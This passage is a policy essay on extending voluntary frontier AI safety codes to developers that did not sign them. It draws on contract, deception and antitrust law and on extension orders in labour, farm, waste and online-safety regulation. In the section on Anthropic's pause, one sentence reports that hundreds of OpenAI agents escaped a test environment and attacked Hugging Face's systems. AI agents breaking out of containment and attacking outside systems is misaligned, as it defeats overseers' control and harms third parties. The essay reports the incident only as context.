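# Extending industry safety codes to non-signatories through law

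## What is an industry safety code, and whom does it bind?

An industry code is a set of rules or commitments that firms in a trade draw up or accept for their own conduct. Advertisers, chemical makers, banks and stockbrokers have had them, often in the hope of avoiding legislation. A safety code is an industry code that deals with harm. It covers how firms test a product, when they hold it back, and whom they tell when something goes wrong. A firm that has accepted a code is a signatory, and a firm in the same industry that has not is an outsider.

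In artificial intelligence (AI), the most relevant firms are the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Since 2023 these companies have accepted several voluntary codes on catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A developer that has not accepted a code has no obligations under it, however dangerous its models may be.

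The reason is privity, an old rule of contract law under which a contract creates duties only for the parties to it. Two developers who agree to test their models for six weeks before release cannot bind a third to do the same. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court majority wrote that "it goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty". The rule usefully stops firms from writing their rivals' obligations, but it also lets the firm with the least interest in safety avoid a code's duties by declining to sign. The code may still have some effect on that firm, because a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but only after an accident has caused harm.

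### What a signatory risks

Even a signatory may face little legal risk for breaking a code. Other parties can sue it for breach of contract only if the code is a contract. A trade association's rules usually are, because a firm agrees to them when it joins and pays its dues. A public pledge usually is not, because nobody gave the firm anything in return for it and the firm can argue that it never meant to be legally bound.

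An association can also expel a member, which does more harm the more membership is worth. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes the extreme case. Every US brokerage must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body under government supervision, and a permanent bar from FINRA puts a broker out of business. Expulsion is a much smaller threat when a firm can trade without being a member.

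Deception law reaches further because it does not depend on a contract. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive commercial practices, so the Commission can act against a company that advertises a promise and then breaks it. EU law sets more specific conditions. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader misleads consumers if it claims that a code binds it and then breaks one of the code's commitments, provided that the commitment is verifiable and firm rather than vague, and that the breach is likely to sway a purchase. An outsider that promised nothing has not deceived anyone, so these laws do not bind it to the code. A signatory can also escape them by announcing a weaker promise before it breaks the stronger one.

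That leaves reputation, which is the main sanction in AI. Several groups publicly rate AI companies, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, whose expert panel grades nine of them. This sanction can be weak. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticized Anthropic for retreating from a commitment to pause development, but still ranked it first, with a C+.

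### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a US non-profit founded in 2023, is the nearest thing to a trade association for frontier AI safety. Its member firms fund it through fees and sit on its operating board. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it identifies best practices, supports research and helps companies and governments share information about threats, and it does not lobby. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In mid-2025 the Forum's *Membership* page listed them alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Thomas wrote in April 2026 that every major frontier laboratory except Elon Musk's xAI belonged, but this is true only if "major" means American, because the 2025 list contains no Chinese or European developer.

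To join the Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, publish its guidelines for managing them, support safety research, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. It also needs review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". That wording allows for a delay without requiring one, and the criteria do not specify which test results should stop a release, so they are conditions of entry rather than a rulebook. They also filter out the companies that a safety code would most need to reach, since the Forum does not seek to admit developers without "a proven commitment to AI safety".

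Thomas calls the Forum a "proto-SRO". A self-regulatory organization, or SRO, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision, as FINRA does for brokers. Like an SRO, the Forum has member firms and staff who do technical work, but no statute authorizes it, it cannot require firms to join, and no agency supervises it.

### The Seoul commitments

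The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have a wider membership and a more definite text. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen original signatories:

- from North America, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
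- from elsewhere, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (both of Abu Dhabi), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea) and Zhipu.ai (China)

Four more signed by February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported: the chip maker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. (In September 2026 six American companies also signed a White House accord, which is just as voluntary.)

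The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of China's best-known developers, as non-signatories. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the organizers approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed at that stage.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. This document, also called a frontier AI framework, explains how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Each company was to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, describe the safeguards that would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. The company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. It could revise its approach later but had to explain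 why publicly.

The text contains no penalty, no procedure for removing a signatory and no body to judge whether signatories have complied. Governments and other trusted parties may advise on the thresholds, but the company sets them, arranges the tests and interprets the results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories on this ground.

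### How many kept the promise

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the list contained frameworks from eleven of the twenty signatories. Nvidia then published one, which brought the count to twelve by December 2025. Six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices. In September 2026, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found twelve developers with frameworks, only one more than METR had listed about eighteen months earlier.

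In 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu, now called Z.ai, with a published framework. In its July 2026 index, the institute reports that Z.ai has none, which agrees with METR, so twelve is the better figure.

Publishing a framework is easier than setting a condition under which the company stops. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the end of 2025, therefore, six of the twenty signatories had put both halves of the central Seoul promise into a framework.

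The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that four of those six companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger line, some of them by making the pause depend on what competitors do. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

Companies have also often failed to keep their promise to explain changes. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks, commitment by commitment, across twelve revisions, and checked each material change against what the company had published about that revision. Companies failed to disclose 64% of the changes if disclosure means showing what changed and in which direction, and 30% if a bare mention of the commitment or its general class is enough. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. These numbers should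 be treated with some caution, because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently. However, the coding errors would have to be very large for the true share of changes that weakened or removed a commitment to be only half.

It can be hard to hold a company to its framework even if the framework never changes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that a reader often cannot tell whether the company has kept them. This vagueness weakens reputation as a sanction, and it is a bigger problem for deception law, because a deception claim requires a definite statement to compare with the facts.

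### Seven ways for the law to reach an outsider

So the Seoul commitments bind their signatories only loosely, and they don't bind DeepSeek, which hasn't signed them. A government that wants to extend such commitments to non-signatories has several tools, most of them developed in other industries. The table lists these tools in order of how much freedom they leave a non-signatory, from least to most.

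| Legal route | How it works | Example | What the outsider may still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Only members of the industry's rule-making body may do business. | Every US brokerage must join FINRA. | How to use its voice inside the body |
| Statutory backing | A legislature gives legal powers and sanctions to a private or formerly private rule-maker. | Parliament put the UK Takeover Panel's code for company takeovers on a statutory footing in 2006. | Whether to take any part in the rule-maker's work |
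| Extension order | A government makes a private agreement binding on firms that did not sign it. | The Dutch labour minister can extend a sector's collective agreement to all its employers. | Little, until the agreement expires |
| Mandatory standard | A legislature or agency writes a private technical standard into law. | Many US states have adopted the National Electrical Code, which a private association publishes. | Little, though it can lobby officials before they adopt the text |
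| Safe harbour over a universal duty | Every firm has the same legal duty, and those that follow an approved code get an easier way to show that they meet it. | The EU's AI Act works this way with its code of practice for general-purpose models. | How to meet the duty |
| Duty to write and follow one's own framework | Each firm must publish its own safety rules and keep to them. | California's SB 53 puts this duty on large frontier developers. | What its rules contain |
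| Comply or explain | A firm must follow a code's provision or state publicly why it does not. | Companies with shares listed in London report this way on the UK Corporate Governance Code. | Whether to follow the code at all |

In the first four rows, outsiders must follow the same rules as everybody else, but their obligations differ in how open-ended they are. A brokerage that has to join FINRA must pay fees, submit to examinations and obey future rules. A company in a UK takeover must also obey future rules, but it has no organization to join. An extension order or a mandatory standard binds a firm to a text that it can read in advance. These two are similar, but the extension order is a little tighter because a minister mostly accepts the agreement as the parties struck it, while an agency can amend a standard before adopting it.

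Under a safe harbour or any weaker arrangement, a non-signatory still has a choice. A developer that refuses to sign the EU's code must still meet the AI Act's duties, but it can try to do so in its own way. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer decides what goes into that framework, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* observes that much of the law codifies practices that the major companies already claim to follow.

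Comply or explain comes last because a firm can legally reject every provision if it gives its reasons. The order of the last two rows is debatable, though, because a developer with little interest in safety might find it more comfortable to write itself an undemanding framework and keep to it than to explain every year why it ignores a respected code.

The ranking would be different if it were based on how much influence companies have over the rules that bind them. Thomas proposes that Congress require every frontier developer to join a single self-regulatory organization, but would give each a seat on its board. An employer under an extension order, by contrast, has no vote on the agreement it must follow.

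## Do developers need the state to bind those who stay out?

Each of these legal routes takes a choice away from a firm that never agreed to the code, so a government needs a good reason to use one. The usual reason is free-riding, which means that an outsider enjoys the benefits of other firms' caution without paying for any of its own. The argument has four steps:

1. Safety measures cost a developer money or time.
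2. Outsiders share the benefits without paying.
3. Signatories therefore lose ground to outsiders, and sooner or later they weaken their promises.
4. Only the state can lawfully force outsiders to comply.

Thomas applies this argument to AI. A developer that invests more in safety releases its models later and loses customers. It may then lose the investors whose money it needs to train the next model. He writes that OpenAI responded to this pressure by spending less time testing models before release. But many others share the benefits of caution. If a careful developer stops its model from helping someone attack a power grid, its rivals also avoid the public anger that would have followed.

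### A worked example

Suppose an industry has five firms and a safety code. Following the code costs a firm 10. Each firm that follows it makes accidents rarer, which is worth 3 to every firm in the industry, including itself.

If all five firms follow the code, each receives 15 and pays 10, which leaves it with 5. If nobody follows it, each gets 0, so all the firms are better off with the code. But a firm that stays out while the other four comply receives 12 and pays nothing. The table shows what one firm gets, depending on what the others do.

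| Other firms that follow the code | Payoff if this firm follows it | Payoff if this firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |

In every row, the firm is 7 better off ignoring the code. Complying costs it 10 and brings it only 3, while its rivals gain 12 between them. A firm that cares only about its own payoff will therefore ignore the code whatever it expects the others to do, and if all five firms do this, each ends up with 0.

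A penalty reverses this choice if the firm expects it to cost more than 7. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If a regulator catches half of all violators, the fine must be above 14, and if it catches one in ten, the fine must be above 70. When the penalty is high enough, all five firms comply, each gets 5, and nobody pays a fine, so even a selfish firm might lobby for a law that binds it. A reward worth more than 7 would also work, and it need not come from a government.

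The table also shows that a code is worth keeping for its signatories with one outsider but not with two. Four signatories get 2 each, compared with 0 if there is no code, but three get −1 each and would do better to abandon it. The four could keep the code going without the state if each promised to comply only as long as the other three did, because a firm that left would then end the code and get 0 instead of 2. They would need to be able to check on one another, and the outsider would still get 12.

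Real developers don't know these numbers, and the example leaves out direct competition. If customers moved from the signatories to the outsider, the gain from staying out would be larger than 7.

### Anthropic's change of policy

The best-known evidence that competition weakens promises comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The original version of its frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

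Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem" in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer paused while others carried on. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

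Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, the company defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes that it has "a significant lead".
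- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match their level of protection and delay until it does.

It makes no promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is exactly the situation that an uncooperative outsider would create.

Anthropic's reasoning goes further than the free-rider argument. In the worked example, a firm that is the only one to follow the code loses 7, though it still makes everyone else safer. But Anthropic claims that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because a careful developer that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research. This belief suits a company that wants to keep building, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". Version 3.0 is therefore evidence that a company will weaken a promise because it expects to fall behind, but it does not show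 that Anthropic had already fallen behind.

Competition was also only part of the explanation. Thomas writes that the competitive structure left Anthropic "no choice", but Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests often left unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement, such as a security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND calls "currently not possible". A law binding Anthropic's rivals would address competition but would not make the test results clearer.

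The same announcement contains evidence against the first step of the argument, at least for moderate measures. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it says it did so alone and at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, though no law required them to. But Anthropic doubts that a company acting alone will be able to afford the more expensive safeguards.

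People disagree about how much the policy changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone who had pushed for the change, says Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter replied that the old text read as an unconditional promise, and that making it conditional was a "massive" change. If the essay is right, the original promise was weaker than many readers thought, because it depended partly on what other developers did.

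Anthropic has since shown that it can pause without having promised to. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November, Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI had already paused some training and its work on the Astra model after hundreds of its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

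So competition does not make restraint impossible, but both cases are weaker evidence against the free-rider argument than they seem. OpenAI stopped after its own accident, when continuing had become risky for OpenAI itself. Anthropic's pause covers general release, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also asks for legislation.

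### Why firms cannot simply boycott outsiders

Signatories could try to enforce a code themselves. For example, those that own data centres might agree not to rent computing power to a developer that has not signed. In the United States, such an agreement would probably break antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade.

The leading case involves the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members included 176 garment makers who regarded the copying of their dress designs as unethical. The guild sent "shoppers" to inspect stores, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books and fined those that broke its rules. It put the names of uncooperative retailers on red cards, and members refused to sell to them. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because they were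 threatened with this boycott.

In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the US Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the guild's boycott. The Court described the guild as "an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for interstate commerce and punished violations. The guild wanted to prove that the boycott was reasonable and necessary, but the Court held that this was irrelevant. Even if copying had been illegal in every state, the firms would have had no right to band together to suppress it. An AI safety code with inspectors, tribunals, fines and a blacklist would look very similar to the guild's system.

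A statute can permit an industry body to act against outsiders in ways that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, but only within limits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms that did not belong to it. It gave the firms no warning and refused to explain. The Supreme Court held that this was a group boycott and illegal unless another law justified it. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to regulate themselves, which could justify some such conduct, but not cutting off the two firms without a hearing. The dissent observed that almost every act of self-regulation by an exchange involves an actual or threatened boycott, which suggests that an industry body can do little to outsiders without legal authority.

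*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows why courts are suspicious even of genuine safety codes. When makers of steel electrical conduit learned that the National Electrical Code might approve competing plastic conduit, they recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote the proposal down. The Supreme Court held that the leading steel producer had no immunity from antitrust law, even though many states adopt the code as legislation. It accepted that private standards can benefit consumers when they rest on expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested firms from biasing the result.

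Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts have mostly treated boycotts as automatically illegal only when the firms involved have market power or control something their rivals need, and have judged other boycotts by their effects on competition. Large AI developers and cloud companies could easily meet either condition. A safety justification would not necessarily protect them, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endangered the public.

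Antitrust law leaves more room for cooperation among willing firms. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, current and former officials doubt that AI companies need a special exemption to work together on safety. An agreement to slow down is riskier because it can look like a cartel's agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight warn that existing statutes only partly protect such agreements.

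In September 2026, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers against new competitors. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether firms that coordinate a slower rollout need special protection.

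Such an exemption would let the signatories slow down together, but an outsider could carry on as before unless the exemption also allowed a boycott.

### Could private pressure do the job?

The fourth step of the argument is too strong, because antitrust law mainly targets agreements. A customer, insurer or cloud company acting alone can usually refuse to deal with a developer it considers unsafe. If enough of them refused, staying out of a code might cost the developer more than it saved.

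Amodei argues that companies already feel pressure to match each other's responsible practices, and calls this a "Race to the Top". He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in, which would give rival companies a false impression of its importance. He also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", in which case matching them would not be enough.

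Insurers have a financial interest in preventing accidents, but their record is mixed. Thomas notes that cyber insurers reduced their customers' risks only after decades of failure, largely by getting them to adopt basic precautions such as prompt software updates. This suggests insurers are better at eliminating bad practice than at finding the best practice for a new technology. They also struggle to cover catastrophes. The whole pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and the government provides further cover beyond that. A developer that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has little reason to insure against the full damage.

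Cloud companies have more leverage, since a developer without its own data centres cannot train a frontier model without renting chips. A provider could require customers to follow a safety code as a term of its contract. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power while also developing models or investing in companies that do, so they would be policing their own customers and competitors. A developer refused by one provider may also go to another, and a joint refusal by providers would raise the boycott problem again.

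Governments can also limit their purchases to developers that follow a code. This doesn't require a legal duty on all developers, but it affects only companies that want government contracts. A developer that gives its models away or sells mainly in another country can ignore the requirement.

Opponents of legislation also argue that law can freeze bad rules in place. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026. According to the July version, the company changed its threshold for automated AI research twice and its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons once. A legislature that had copied the February thresholds into a statute would have had to amend it within weeks to keep up. Weak rules are also a danger, because a company that has met its legal duty may see little reason to do more. Legislators can reduce both problems by writing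 a general duty into the statute and letting a supervised body update the details, although the government must have enough control over that body for the arrangement to be constitutional.

### What each side would need to show

Supporters of a binding law need evidence, beyond a list of broken promises, that a particular safety measure costs a developer more than it returns, and that the outsiders are capable enough to take customers from the signatories or cause serious harm themselves. An outsider whose models are years behind the frontier gives signatories little excuse to weaken their promises. Supporters also have to show that the law would reach these outsiders and that the expected penalty would exceed the gain from staying out. The evidence so far supports requiring long delays and very strict security more than it supports requiring ordinary testing or published frameworks, which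 several companies adopted voluntarily.

People who favor relying on private pressure need to show that it works on the companies that stay out, not only on those that already want a reputation for safety. They also need cases in which it kept a company to an expensive precaution while a rival went ahead. Anthropic's pause may become one. If a close competitor releases a more capable model and Anthropic still holds its own back, the free-rider argument will look weaker. If Anthropic resumes and blames the competition, supporters of legislation will have a much clearer example than version 3.0.

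## How does a government extend an agreement to firms that did not sign?

If most of an industry has already agreed on a set of rules, a government can impose them on the remaining firms through an extension order instead of writing its own. European labour ministries have issued such orders for about a century, mostly for collective agreements, in which employers and unions settle pay and hours for a whole sector. The United States tried something similar with industry codes in 1933, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission give a code of practice general validity. The labour orders have the longest record, and economists have measured their effects on firms that had not signed the agreements.

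Unless the government extends it, a collective agreement binds only the employers that signed it, directly or through an association, according to Stichting van de Arbeid (2025), a Dutch foundation run by employers and unions. A Dutch act of 1937 allows a minister to order that an agreement apply to every employer in the sector. The government wanted industrial peace, and its explanatory memorandum, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*, credits collective agreements with bringing order and calm to industries that had known constant conflict. Extension is still controversial. It comes up in almost every political debate about Dutch collective bargaining, according to AWVN's *Wet op het algemeen verbindend verklaren van cao's* (2019), a history by an employers' association.

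### From application to expiry

Procedures differ between countries, but most go through these stages:

1. The parties to the agreement apply to the government. In the Netherlands one side can apply alone, while German law has required a joint application since 2014.
2. Officials check whether the agreement already covers enough of the industry. The minimum share is the representativeness threshold.
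3. The government publishes the application, so that outsiders can see what may soon bind them.
4. Outsiders object. In Germany they normally have at least three weeks to send written comments, and they can also speak at a public hearing.
5. The government decides whether extension would serve the public interest. The German labour ministry also needs the consent of a committee of three employers' and three workers' representatives.
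6. Some outsiders receive exemptions. The Dutch minister can exempt a company that has its own collective agreement and differs in important ways from the rest of the sector.
7. The minister issues the order, and the agreement now binds every employer within its scope.
8. The order expires. In Germany this happens when the underlying agreement runs out, though the ministry and the committee can repeal the order earlier, according to the text of the law that the legal publisher Haufe reproduces.

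These checks can be a formality. Before 2011, Portuguese officials estimated how many workers an extension would affect and heard objections, but they approved almost every extension after about six months, according to *No Extension without Representation* (Hijzen and Martins, 2020). The extensions were also retroactive, so a firm that had not signed the original agreement owed its workers back pay from the day that agreement took effect.

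In Germany, a tied committee vote defeats an application to extend an agreement, so the employers' half of the committee can block an extension that both sides of the industry concerned have requested. Freie Hansestadt Bremen (2021), one of Germany's federal states, proposed requiring a majority to reject a joint application and requiring the committee to publish its reasons.

### How much of the industry must already agree

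The main legal texts set very different thresholds.

| Law | Share that the agreement must cover | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch act of 1937 | A majority of the sector's workers that the minister considers "important" | No clause may force firms to join an association |
| Germany until 2014 | Employers with at least 50% of the workers concerned | Public interest |
| Germany since 2014 | No fixed share | Public interest |
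| EU farm law, interbranch organization | Two thirds of volume | A permitted aim, and no damage to outsiders |
| EU farm law, producer organization | Two thirds of volume (60% for fruit and vegetables) and more than half of the producers | A permitted aim, and no damage to outsiders |
| EU farm law, limits on the supply of products with protected regional names | Two thirds of the producers and two thirds of production | No price fixing and no barrier to new entrants |

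The Dutch threshold is deliberately flexible. An early draft required "an important majority", and the Tweede Kamer's amended bill, *Gewijzigd ontwerp van wet*, let the minister judge whether a majority was important. The ministry later published its criteria so that outsiders as well as negotiators would know them. In practice, an agreement normally qualifies if it covers 60% of the sector's workers, and normally doesn't if it covers less than 55%.

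Germany used to extend an agreement only if the employers bound by it employed at least 50% of the workers in its scope. This threshold became harder to reach as fewer employers joined associations. Däubler (2012) reported that collective agreements protected only about 60% of German workers, and argued for extending them more readily, as France and Spain did. The 2014 reform removed the 50% rule. The ministry must still find that extension is in the public interest, which is normally the case if the agreement has become predominant in its field or if extension is needed to protect agreed terms against harmful economic developments. Judging whether an agreement is predominant still involves some counting, but the ministry can consider firms that follow the agreement without being bound by it.

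A strict threshold can be hard to keep, as Portugal's experience shows. In 2012 it began to require that the employers in the signatory association employ at least half of the sector's workers. Most existing agreements fell well short of that. In 2014 the government added an easier alternative, that more than 30% of the association's members be small or medium-sized firms, and in 2017 it dropped the representativeness criteria altogether.

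EU farm law is a closer model for safety codes, because it can extend rules about how firms make a product. Regulation 1308/2013 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex 2026) allows a member state to extend a recognized organization's rules to non-members at the organization's request. The organization may be a producer organization, which consists of farmers, or an interbranch organization, which also includes processors or traders. The regulation lists fourteen permitted aims, including production rules stricter than the law requires, environmental protection, market reporting and the prevention of food safety risks.

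Several provisions protect outsiders. The extended rules must not damage other operators or keep new ones out, the member state must publish them in full, and the European Commission can require their repeal. The ban on damage probably covers only damage beyond the ordinary cost of compliance, since a literal reading would rule out almost any costly rule. Under *Producer Organisations* (2018), the detailed EU rules for fruit and vegetables, a rule must normally have been in force among members for a year before extension, and it can bind outsiders for no more than three years. A member state can waive the one-year requirement for rules with certain aims, including environmental protection and food safety.

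To limit free-riding, the regulation also lets a member state make outsiders who benefit from an organization's work pay all or part of what members pay towards the direct costs of that work. Outsiders who pay can ask to see the relevant parts of the budget. A similar rule for AI could make xAI contribute to the Frontier Model Forum's safety research, which xAI's rivals currently fund.

The last row of the table matters for proposals to slow AI development, because an agreement to delay powerful models restricts output, as a limit on sales of a regional cheese does. EU farm law treats supply limits as more dangerous than other rules and requires much wider consent for them. By analogy, developers would need more support to have the state extend a joint slowdown than to have it extend a testing standard.

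### Waste funds and online safety codes

Dutch environmental law applies the same method to waste. Producers agree to pay into a joint fund that arranges the collection and recycling of their used products. The minister can then make the agreement binding on every company that puts such products on the Dutch market, and has done so for products including packaging and electrical equipment. The aim is again to prevent free-riding, since a company that paid nothing would still have its old fridges collected. The packaging scheme generally charges nothing to companies that market less than 50,000 kilograms of packaging a year.

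A fee is easier to extend to non-signatories than a standard of conduct, because officials can weigh packaging and send a bill, but they cannot measure whether a developer took a dangerous test result seriously. An AI agreement modelled on packaging-waste agreements might therefore begin with a levy to fund a shared testing laboratory and leave the rules on releases to other legislation.

Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 extends rules of conduct to companies that did not agree to them. It divides the online industry into eight sections, such as social media, search engines and app stores. An association that represents a section drafts a code and consults the public. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, can register the code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". The code then covers every company in that section, including those outside the association. If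 a company breaks the code, the Commissioner can order it to comply. A court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million on a company that ignores the order.

The Australian law has no numerical threshold. The Commissioner only has to be satisfied that the association represents its section of the industry. But she can refuse a weak code and write a binding standard herself, a power that a labour minister issuing an extension order usually lacks. In 2023 she registered five codes and rejected two because their safeguards were inadequate. One of the rejected codes covered messaging, and the other covered a broad group of websites and file-storage services. She delayed deciding on the search-engine code because search companies had begun to add generative AI, and later accepted a version that dealt with it. Her own standards replaced the two rejected codes in December 2024. One applies to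 some high-risk generative AI services and to platforms that distribute AI models.

This is the closest precedent for a frontier AI code, although the codes and standards mostly concern illegal and harmful content, such as child abuse material, and not the catastrophic risks of a new model. If the regulator can write a stricter code itself, the industry has a reason to draft a serious one. Where the government can only extend an agreement the industry has already made, an industry that refuses to agree faces no binding rule.

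### Ten developers, four signatories

Suppose a country has ten AI developers and four of them sign a safety code. Those four earn 85% of the industry's revenue, use 75% of its training compute (the computing power used to build models), and employ 58% of its staff. Whether the government may extend the code to the other six depends on which law it copies.

| Test | What the signatories have | Result |
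|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of volume, measured by revenue | 85% | Pass |
| Two thirds of volume, measured by compute | 75% | Pass |
| Half of the workforce (Germany until 2014) | 58% | Pass |
| An "important" majority of the workforce (Netherlands) | 58% | The minister decides |
| More than half of the firms | 40% | Fail |
| Two thirds of the firms | 40% | Fail |

Under EU farm law, an interbranch organization could have this code extended, but a producer organization would need two more signatures because it must also pass the test by number of firms. The six firms that did not sign have 15% of the revenue between them, an average of 2.5% each, so two very small companies could decide the outcome. The test by number protects small firms from a code written by large ones, but it also lets them hold up a rule that most of the industry, by revenue, already follows.

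The definition of the industry can matter more than the threshold for support. If four of ten developers signed a code, they would be a minority. But if the code applied only to developers above a certain size, and three of the non-signatories were smaller than that, the four would be a majority of the remaining seven. The code would then pass a simple majority test without any developer changing its mind. A government should therefore define the industry before it counts signatures, and should not leave the definition to the applicants.

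### Revenue, compute or headcount?

Counting employees works for a collective agreement because the agreement governs those employees. It is a poor measure for an AI safety code because a small team can train a dangerous model, and a large developer may employ thousands of salespeople whose work has nothing to do with safety.

Revenue is easier to audit, and it shows who would gain or lose customers under the code. But a company that gives its model away may earn very little from it, even if many people use it. DeepSeek's sales, for instance, greatly understate its influence. It is also hard to tell how much revenue comes from AI at a company such as Google, which earns most of its money from advertising and uses AI throughout its products.

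Compute is the closest of the three to the source of the risk, and US statutes already use it to define a frontier developer. Its main weakness is that companies rarely publish exact figures, and a government cannot easily check the figures of a developer that trains its models abroad. Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger, because better methods let a company build an equally capable model with less of it.

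The best choice is probably compute used to train frontier models over the past year or two, combined with a count of the firms above the legal threshold. The compute test would show that the code is workable for the firms doing most of the risky training. The count would prevent one or two very large firms from passing the test alone.

Broad industry support would not show that an AI safety code is strict enough. A collective agreement has two opposing sides, and a union will not usually sign one that gives its members nothing. Developers who write a safety code have no such opponent, so even 85% of the industry could agree on a useless one. The public-interest review would therefore have to be more demanding for an AI code than for a wage agreement, with officials asking whether the rules reduce the risk as well as whether the industry accepts them.

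### What happened to outsiders

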